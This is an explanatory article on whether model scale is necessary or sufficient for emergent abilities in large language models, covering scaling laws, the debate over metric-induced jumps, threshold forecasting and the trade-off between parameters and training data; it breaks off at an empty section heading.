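# Emergent capabilities in large language models: is scale necessary, sufficient, or neither?

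## What emergence, scale, and necessary and sufficient conditions mean

An emergent ability of a large language model is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. The phrase became common in 2022, after several research groups had noticed that models in a series failed at some task, such as adding three-digit numbers, until they reached a certain size. Researchers still disagree about whether size causes these abilities. Larger models are usually also trained on more and better text, so an ability can appear in a larger model without depending on its size. Size is not necessary for an ability if some smaller model could have it, and not sufficient if some model of the larger size could lack it.

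CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer on emergence that dangerous abilities would be harder to handle if they arrived without warning. Whether scale is necessary also affects who could build a model with such abilities, because only a few organisations can pay for an enormous training run.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Nearly all current language models are neural networks called transformers, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. A model's parameters start out random, and a number called the random seed fixes their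 starting values and the order of the data. During pretraining, the network works through a huge body of text in batches. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly so that the model would give the actual next tokens a higher probability. Nobody enters facts or grammar by hand. CSET borrows the phrase "discovered, not designed" to describe what the finished model can do.

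The data mixture is the proportion of each kind of text in the training data, such as web pages or computer code. The usual measure of how well pretraining has gone is the pretraining loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over a large sample of text. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%.

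"Scale" is the size of a training run, measured in parameters, training tokens or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations the run takes). Compute is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its run took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ operations.

Post-training follows pretraining. Developers train the model further, either on worked examples (fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Prompting changes no parameters. The user writes the task into the text the model continues, and in few-shot prompting adds a few solved examples. Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers, and it grows when the model writes out long reasoning before its final answer.

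### The scaling law

Loss falls with scale so regularly that a short formula describes it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this one:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the final pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens; the other symbols are constants to be fitted. L₀ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from using only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Newer work still uses this form. For example, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models (2025)* fits it to models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token.

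*Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists the constants from the DeepMind fit as L₀ = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, a model of unlimited size trained on 300 billion tokens would still have a loss of about 1.94, because adding parameters does not shrink the data term. The predicted loss is about the same for DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. So even for next-token prediction, adding parameters without adding data does not lower the loss below a certain point.

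### Emergent abilities

The formula describes average performance over all kinds of text, and a single task can behave differently. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models." Academic work uses this definition most, according to the survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Wei and colleagues also describe a typical curve in which performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

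As CSET observes, the one-sentence definition does not include suddenness, although Wei and colleagues clearly exclude abilities that improve smoothly. The wider definition is better for a question about causes, because an ability that improves gradually with size may depend on size just as much as one that jumps, so "emergent ability" has that wider meaning from here on. Whether the jumps are real or result from how researchers score answers is a separate dispute, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still reports alongside the 2022 definition.

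Three-digit addition is the standard example. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, all on the same amount of text, and *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) reports how often each size added three-digit numbers correctly. The table lists these accuracies beside the loss that the DeepMind formula gives for a model of each size trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula's constants come from DeepMind's models, not OpenAI's, so the losses are only rough estimates.

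| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Three-digit sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 2.13 | about 1% |
| 13 billion | 2.09 | 8% |
| 175 billion | 2.00 | 80% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from about 12% to 13.5%, while the model goes from almost never adding correctly to usually doing so. Ganguli and colleagues see these results as compatible because any one task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts. Performance on one task can therefore change quickly while overall performance changes slowly, much as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages do.

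The example also shows that a claim about "the ability to add" has to state which sums and what accuracy. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition as emerging at 13 billion parameters, where GPT-3 gets 8% of the sums right, far better than guessing. If the model had to be right more than half the time, the threshold would be somewhere above 13 billion, and of the sizes in the table only the largest would pass. The length of the numbers matters too. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models on random sums of up to 100 digits and concluded that the architectures, data mixtures and training practices then in use were "not sufficient" for accurate addition.

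Wei and colleagues did not claim that any particular scale is required. They call scale "not the singular factor" and expect better data, architectures and training methods to bring abilities to smaller models. This had already happened once. One group had found that training a model to follow instructions helped only at about 68 billion parameters and above, but another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. Smaller models can now do addition too. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with no post-training scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition.

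"Emergent" has another common meaning, which is easy to run together with this one. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that some researchers apply the word to any capacity that nobody explicitly trained a model to have, such as reasoning by analogy. The two meanings come apart. Small models pick up a good deal of grammar that nobody set them as a task, and because small models have it, it is not emergent in the 2022 sense. Conversely, an explicitly trained skill can depend on size: Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to write out intermediate results helped with eight-digit addition only from about 40 million parameters upwards. (In complexity science the word has a further meaning, to do with whether a system of many parts allows a simpler description.)

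In the 2022 sense, whether an ability is emergent depends on a comparison between smaller and larger models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that if people had only ever used sufficiently large models, they could not have called any ability emergent with respect to scale.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition is one without which the result does not occur, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees the result. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003), using the key is necessary for opening a locked door without force, and being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk. Both kinds of claim are "if" statements, and in standard logic "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false.

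Scale is sufficient for an ability if every large model has it, so the only counterexample is a large model that lacks it. Scale is necessary if every model with the ability is large, so the only counterexample is a small model that has it.

| | Has the capability | Lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Large model** | Fits both claims | Refutes "scale is sufficient" |
| **Small model** | Refutes "scale is necessary" | Fits both claims |

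People usually cite large models that succeed and small models that fail as evidence of emergence, but these cases cannot refute the claim that scale is necessary or the claim that it is sufficient. Refuting those claims takes a small model that succeeds or a large one that fails, and Wei and colleagues report both. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion performed near chance. Google's PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters and less training compute. If "large" means more than 100 billion parameters, PaLM shows that being large was not necessary for these tasks, and the other two models show that it was not sufficient. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain the results, but nobody had tested the differences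 one at a time because doing so was expensive.

We can test whether scale is necessary or sufficient only if we specify what size counts as "large." GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, when the prompt contained one example. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes they had proposed. GPT-3's failure showed that 175 billion parameters were not enough, but it left open whether 540 billion would be. If no size is specified, someone who claims that scale is sufficient can answer every failure by raising the threshold.

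The refuting cell for small models that have an ability is also easier to fill than the one for large models that lack it. A single good demonstration shows that a small model has an ability. But as CSET stresses, evaluations can generally show that a capability is present, not that it is absent, and someone may later find a prompt that reveals the ability in a large model that seemed to lack it. An empty cell is weak evidence too. If nobody has found a capable small model, the reason may be that nobody has trained one in the right way.

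Even if both refuting cells stayed empty after a serious search, that would not show what causes what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar." Lambert's remarks may make seminars good, or Lambert may say little but be good at choosing which seminars to attend. The sentence is true either way, but Lambert is the reason the seminar was good only in the first case. A model's size could likewise be a reliable sign that its developers had good data and skilled staff.

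### Needed for what, and given what?

Every claim of this kind also depends on what one holds fixed. The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, makes this point about causes in general and calls the background against which one looks for a difference the causal field. The influenza virus explains why some people in the general population catch influenza and others do not, but it cannot explain why only some of the people exposed to it fall ill, since all of them were exposed. Similarly, the models in the GPT-3 series were trained on the same amount of text but vary in size, and size separates those that can add from those that cannot, but size cannot explain any difference in how well models add if they all have 8 billion parameters.

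For language models, the statement that an ability "needs" a certain size has at least four readings.

The claim that scale is necessary may concern what a network can *represent*, meaning whether any setting of its parameters would do the task, regardless of whether training could find that setting. Wei and colleagues give two intuitions for why there should be a minimum size. A task done in sequential steps may require a number of layers at least proportional to the number of steps, and a model that answers factual questions from memory needs enough parameters to hold the facts.

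It may concern what a model can *learn from a given data mixture*. The GPT-3 figures are evidence of this kind. With the text GPT-3 was trained on, and that amount of it, 13 billion parameters were too few for reliable three-digit addition.

Or it may concern what a model can *learn from any data at all*, including data made for the purpose. In this sense, addition needs far less scale. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) reports a model of 582 million parameters, about a three-hundredth of GPT-3's size, that was trained on addition and partly taught itself longer and longer sums. It eventually added 30-digit numbers with 88% accuracy and no written working. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2, the smaller predecessor of GPT-3, on numbers split into their digits. GPT-2 then did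 well on the four- and five-digit problems that GPT-3 did poorly on. When GPT-3 was shown the same method in a prompt, without training, it did worse than in OpenAI's original results.

The last reading concerns what a model can display under a given prompt and amount of inference compute. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared the same models at different reasoning settings. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right at the maximum setting and 14.2% at the minimum; for addition, the figures were 98.4% and 76.6%. An experimenter who used only the minimum setting might have concluded that GPT-5 was too small to multiply.

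For a given architecture and way of answering, these four thresholds come in a fixed order. If a model displays an ability under some prompt, it has learned that ability from its data mixture. If it learned the ability from that mixture, the ability can be learned from some data, and the network can represent anything that training can find. So representing a solution requires the smallest size of the four, or ties for it, and displaying the ability requires the largest. The way of answering has to be held fixed because a model that writes out its working does not have to fit the whole calculation into one pass through its layers.

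Much apparent disagreement comes from mixing up these readings. The 582-million-parameter model shows that long addition does not inherently require billions of parameters, but a model that learns arithmetic only in passing, from ordinary text, may still need to be much larger. A failure under one prompt does not settle any of the other readings.

### A necessary part of a sufficient package

A cause can be neither necessary nor sufficient for its effect. Mackie's best-known example is a house fire that experts trace to a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because there would have been no fire without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. Mackie explains that the short-circuit, the inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler were together sufficient,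 but that the other two would not have been sufficient without the short-circuit. The short-circuit was an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that was itself unnecessary but sufficient. Mackie called such a part an inus condition, from the initials of his own wording.

A is an inus condition of a result P if P occurs exactly when "(A and X) or Y" holds, where neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the other conditions A needs to produce P, and Y for all the other ways P can occur. If there are no other ways, Y drops out and A is necessary. If A needs no other conditions, X drops out and A is sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) treats these as limiting cases of the same scheme.

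Question-answering in Persian fits the scheme well. Wei and colleagues read the BIG-Bench results as showing that success took both PaLM's training data and a size of 62 billion parameters. Larger models with other data failed, and so did smaller versions of PaLM. On this reading, size was a necessary part of a combination that was sufficient for success, and a different combination may succeed with a smaller model. On Mackie's account, one can also have good grounds for calling the short-circuit a cause without being able to list everything in X and Y. Similarly, one can have good grounds for calling size a cause when a laboratory has not published its data mixture.

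The scheme has two weaknesses that matter here. It treats a result as either happening or not, whereas accuracy rises by degrees, from 1% to 8% to 80%. Mackie regarded necessity and sufficiency as special cases of a more general relation in which one quantity depends on another. The more serious weakness is that a factor can pass the test by accompanying the result without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of factory hooters that sound in Manchester at five o'clock, when workers in London go home. With suitable background conditions, the Manchester hooters count as an inus condition of the Londoners' leaving, though both happen because it is five o'clock. Philosophers have proposed several repairs and still argue over them. Mackie's own rough remedy was to ask what would happen if someone intervened. If someone silenced the Manchester hooters, the Londoners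 would still go home. The equivalent experiment for a language model is to change its size while keeping the data, training method and prompt the same.

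## Checking whether the capability really appeared suddenly

Before looking for the cause of a jump in ability, it makes sense to check that the jump was real. Some ways of computing a test score from a model's outputs make steady progress look like a sudden rise. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that this explains many of the reported jumps. They used "emergent" only for abilities that appear sharply and at a model size nobody could foresee, so their argument is about suddenness.

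### How steady improvement can look like a jump

The argument starts from the scaling law. If the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, the probability of getting a token right, p = exp(−loss), rises smoothly too. Now suppose that the answer to a question is L tokens long, and that the researcher gives a point only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of earning the point is p multiplied by itself L times:

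accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L × loss per token)

The table works this out for answers of ten tokens.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

As p rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the model's mistakes fall from five to two, but its score on whole answers rises only to 11%. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.99, mistakes fall by about two more, and the score jumps to 90%. The middle column shows no such jump. It is close to token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer.

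Longer answers also raise the model size at which a capability seems to appear. By the formula, accuracy passes one half when the loss per token drops below 0.69/L, which is about 0.14 for five tokens and 0.07 for ten. A ten-token task can seem to emerge at a larger scale than a five-token one even if each step is equally hard. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that mistakes are not independent, since one missed carry when adding numbers can make several digits wrong. They use the formula for the shape of the curve, not for exact values.

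A short test or a shortage of large models in the series can also exaggerate a jump. A model with p = 0.50 gets one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten and seem to lack the capability entirely. Having few large models leaves a wide gap in the data where the rise takes place.

### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

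Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the argument on the GPT-3 models then publicly available, which came in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. Their accuracy on whole answers showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits, but the same outputs improved steadily with size when scored by token edit distance. The researchers then generated many more questions and found that every model, even the smallest, got whole answers right more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

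"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" next examines BIG-Bench. If an ability itself jumps, the jump should show up under any reasonable score. Of the 39 preferred scores for BIG-Bench tasks, at most five showed possible emergence. In a hand-made list of emergent abilities, more than 92% of the cases came from just two scores. Exact string match gives a point only for a perfect answer, and multiple-choice grade gives a point only if the right option gets the highest probability. The 92% figure needs some care, because a score used by many tasks will account for many of the jumps whether or not it is all-or-nothing. The rescoring of Google's LaMDA models is more direct evidence. On tasks where LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth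 (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

In the last test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image tasks where nobody had reported any. For small networks that compress and rebuild photographs, error fell smoothly as network size increased. When the researchers counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability to rebuild photographs abruptly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly on single images, but their performance appeared to jump when they had to get several images in a row right.

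These experiments show that the choice of score alone can produce a jump, but not that every jump comes about this way. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities, as they define the term.

### Why multiple-choice tests are harder to explain away

The p^L formula is most convincing for long answers. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, and when L = 1 the formula adds no curve. For these tests, the argument has to be that all-or-nothing grading hides a gradual shift in the model's probabilities. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that the smooth scores used to reveal this shift do not measure the skill.

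Du and colleagues illustrate their objection to the Brier score with two models that have learned no connection between questions and answers. Each question has four options, and each letter is correct equally often. One model always puts all its probability on A. It gets a Brier score of 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. The other model gives every option 25% and scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less overconfident, and only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing. Du and colleagues then reexamined the LaMDA results. Assuming that the published scores had been divided by the number of options, only the largest model beat guessing on the four tasks shown.

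The probability of the correct option has a similar flaw, because a model that gets better at English in general will assign a higher probability to every option, including the wrong ones. Mengzhou Xia and colleagues found in 2023 that the probability of the correct option improves smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues point out that the wrong options also became more likely in Xia's data, and that the probabilities of the right and wrong options began to separate only at the end of training.

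Du and colleagues scored models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on a Chinese equivalent. They used accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. On all three measures, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then they improved.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) help explain why the skill does not track the smooth quantity. Using five families of open models, they calculated how closely the score on each question tracked training compute at each stage of scoring. On a set of hard school science questions, the raw log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed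 options added up to one, only 40% of the questions still passed that mark. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the link further.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option out of four a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets the whole remaining 0.6. Forecasting the 0.4 is therefore not enough to predict whether the model answers correctly, and Schaeffer and colleagues explain that averaging over many questions does not cancel out the fluctuations in the wrong options' probabilities. Using the Brier score does not restore predictability, because it depends on those probabilities too.

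On multiple-choice tests, a smooth curve and a jump can both accurately describe the same models. The probability of the right answer may rise steadily while the ability to tell it from the wrong ones stays at zero for a long time. Because the test is meant to measure that ability, the argument that the jump comes from the metric is much weaker here than it is for long sums.

### Jumps in the probability itself

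The metric argument also assumes that p rises smoothly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. In one task, the model saw a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, which it had to supply. The answer is one token long and its probability is continuous, so neither long answers nor all-or-nothing grading can create a jump. Even so, the probability stayed very small for much of training and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The rise coincided with changes in which earlier tokens the model drew information from.

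These jumps happen during training, within a model of fixed size, and at times that vary across seeds and even across prompts within the same task. An average over many prompts or runs would therefore look much smoother than any single case, so a smooth benchmark curve does not show that a model learned each part of the task smoothly. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, so if models of different sizes all stop training at the same point, the larger ones could have the ability while the smaller ones lack it.

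### Suddenness and the need for scale

If the metric argument fully explains a jump, the capability did not appear suddenly, but it may still have depended on model size. For example, three GPT-3 models, from smallest to largest, got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit sums right. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of each figure, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. This rise is more gradual, but the largest model is still far better than the smallest, even though all three had the same amount of training text. Anyone who needs the whole sum to be right still needs the larger model. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that in many practical and policy settings, the result people care about is all-or-nothing.

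Even a genuine jump doesn't show that model size caused it. In the Pythia experiments, the probability rose sharply while the number of parameters stayed the same.

### How to check a reported jump

The first step is to choose a score that changes gradually and tracks the skill. For long exact answers, token edit distance or the log-probability of the full correct answer usually works, though edit distance can improve when a model learns how many digits a sum has without learning to add. For multiple-choice questions, the score has to compare the right option with the wrong ones, for example by taking the gap in log-probability between the right option and the most probable wrong one. In either case, it helps to work out what a model that ignores the question would score, as Du and colleagues did for the Brier score, and to count only improvement beyond that.

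The test also has to be long enough to detect rare successes. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries, a test needs about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of recording even one correct answer. A model with a true accuracy of 1% or 2% can still score zero on a test of 100 questions.

The models tested should be close together in size. The two largest public GPT-3 models in the arithmetic tests had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap so wide that almost any improvement across it would look sudden. Each size should also have several training runs with different seeds. At the smaller Pythia sizes, some seeds learned the repetition task and others never did, so with only one run per size, the apparent threshold would depend partly on which seed was used.

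Poor tuning can hide an ability in small models too. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters with many different training settings, such as the learning rate. They could not see a scaling law in the loss when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Larger models were much less sensitive to these settings. Giving every size the same modest amount of tuning will therefore hurt small models more and exaggerate the gap between small and large ones.

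Finally, it matters whether someone picked the task and score before seeing the results. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families. That makes tens of thousands of possible curves, and a few of them will probably show a jump by chance.

### Forecasting a threshold from below

A jump would matter less for planning if people could predict it. Prediction is hardest when every existing model is still at the level of guessing, because there is no upward trend to extend. Snell and colleagues found a partial solution. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than prompting does, and fine-tuning on more examples makes it appear in weaker models still. They measured how the threshold moves with the number of examples, then extrapolated back to the few that fit in a prompt to estimate where the ability would appear with prompting alone.

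They describe performance on a task as flat down to some pretraining loss E and then rising in a straight line:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at the floor and A is the steepness of the rise. They fine-tuned saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted the curve E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C to show how the threshold moves as D changes. Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt then gives the forecast for a model with no fine-tuning.

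Snell and colleagues checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on four tests, and all four forecasts were within 0.1 units of loss of the true threshold. They then left out the better 3-billion-parameter copies to see how early the method would have worked. For MMLU, it could forecast the threshold from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to pass it. The figure was 3.9 times for school maths problems, 2.3 times for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times for common-sense questions.

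These results are useful, but the forecasts reach only a short way ahead. GPT-3's 175-billion-parameter model used more than 13 times the compute of its 13-billion-parameter one. An error of 0.1 in loss can also mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues applied the method to a hard programming test on which Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved almost nothing. They forecast that the ability would emerge at a loss 0.15 below that model's, which they translated to about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger model trained on the same data to check this against. OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of the compute, but on tasks where the smaller models were already improving.

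Forecasts can fail above the threshold as well. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or was too noisy or showed too little trend to extrapolate. Small changes in set-up also mattered. One common-sense test followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that differed in details such as the number of answer options.

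Other papers are more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy follows a simple law in training compute. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in conditions. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows simple laws in controlled experiments, but forecasts of task performance are generally much noisier than forecasts of loss. Averaging over tasks also makes performance easier to forecast. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used curves for 17 selected tasks to forecast a combined benchmark score of 0.3837 for a model that later scored 0.3865. Even when the forecast of an average is this accurate, performance on any one task can still jump suddenly.

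*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula to predict how a model's accuracy curve will continue. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped law. In October 2026, however, Lourie, Cho and colleagues still considered forecasts of task performance unreliable, even though they could forecast loss from very small models.

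A different approach is to watch for changes inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, and recorded when each learned to continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the text. A simpler component, which looks back at the previous token, formed first, typically with about 15% of training still to go before the ability appeared. Runs in which this component formed earlier also tended to gain the ability earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977). But in an artificial language where looking back one token was useful in itself, this sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the ability. A stricter rule that combined several signs gave none. The method needs a known precursor, so it cannot yet forecast an ability whose workings nobody has studied.

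## Choosing a measure of scale: parameters, data, compute or loss

Graphs of emergent abilities plot a test score against some measure of scale, usually the number of parameters. But a model with few parameters can still be trained with an enormous amount of compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) explains that developers accept the extra training cost because a small model is cheaper to run for many users. The table compares Llama 3 8B with GPT-3 and two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, estimating training compute as about 6 × parameters × tokens.

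| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 6 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 | 7 × 10²³ |

Llama 3 8B has the fewest parameters of the four models but was trained on the most tokens and with the most compute. If it can do something GPT-3 can do, that ability doesn't require 175 billion parameters. The ability might still require as much compute as GPT-3 used, since Llama 3 8B used more than twice that amount.

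### From bigger models to more data

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted scaling laws to transformers with up to about 1.5 billion parameters to find out how to get the lowest loss from a fixed compute budget. They concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into parameters. For ten times the compute, they recommended about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens, according to DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026). OpenAI broadly followed this recommendation when it built GPT-3.

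Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in 2022. In one of their three methods, they trained models of several sizes with the same compute budget and looked for the size with the lowest loss. They found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many of each. With 1,000 times the compute, the model would be about 170 times larger under Kaplan's recipe and about 32 times larger under DeepMind's.

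DeepMind tested its recipe by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla consistently outperformed Gopher. In DeepMind's formula, limited size accounts for 0.05 of Gopher's loss and limited data for 0.25. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.08 and 0.16, so its smaller size raised the loss slightly, but the extra text lowered it by much more. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares parameters to a telescope's aperture and training data to the exposure time. A small aperture with a long exposure can resolve as much detail as a large aperture with a short one.

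Many of the first reports of emergence, including GPT-3's three-digit addition, came from models trained on little text for their size. With longer training, the same abilities might have appeared in smaller models.

### What went wrong in the first scaling law

Two blog posts in the summer of 2026 reopened the question of why OpenAI's first law differed from DeepMind's. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, treats scaling laws as a guide to dividing compute between parameters and data. As DeepTech深科技 summarises the post, Weng gives two main reasons for the difference. Kaplan's models were small, and a slight error in the slope of a fitted curve grows large when the curve is extended to models hundreds of times bigger. Kaplan also left out the embedding parameters, which convert each token into numbers. These make up a much larger share of a small model than of a big one, so the two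 groups were measuring "model size" differently. On this view, the first law was a fair approximation for small models but did not hold for large ones.

Diogo Almeida, who worked on training methods at OpenAI at the time, says in *Scaling Laws, Honestly* that the first scaling law was wrong because of a bug. According to 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, which details this account, OpenAI trained models of every size on about 130 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate (how far each batch of text moves the parameters) towards zero by the end of the run. A model with a learning rate near zero stops improving even if it has more to learn. The curves therefore flattened, making it look as though more data would not help. The effect was largest for large models because they had the most left to learn.

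The experimental evidence fits Weng's explanation better. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* describes how two teams repeated the work in 2024, changing one factor at a time. Besides the missing parameters, they found that Kaplan had left the network's output layer out of the compute count, had raised the learning rate too slowly early in training for small models, and had not tuned the training settings for each size. Correcting these gave almost exactly DeepMind's result even with a learning rate that never fell, so the falling learning rate is not needed to explain the difference. But Almeida is right that part of the difference came from how OpenAI ran the experiments, which Weng's two reasons do not cover.

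DeepMind also made a mistake, in the one of its three estimates that produced the constants in the loss formula. *Chinchilla scaling*, by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected estimate agrees better with the other two, which strengthens the advice to scale parameters and data together, but losses calculated from the original constants are only approximate. *(Mis)Fitting*, by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that details of the fitting procedure can change a paper's conclusions, and that most papers report too few of them.

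Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter also assumes a supply of fresh text. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) found that when text is limited and a model has to read it repeatedly, the best number of parameters keeps growing with compute. For 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, their law gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as DeepMind's, spread over several models that work together. That figure is a very long extrapolation, but the finding does mean that anyone reporting a count of training tokens should also report how many were new, because a model learns less from text each time it rereads it.

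### Using loss as the measure

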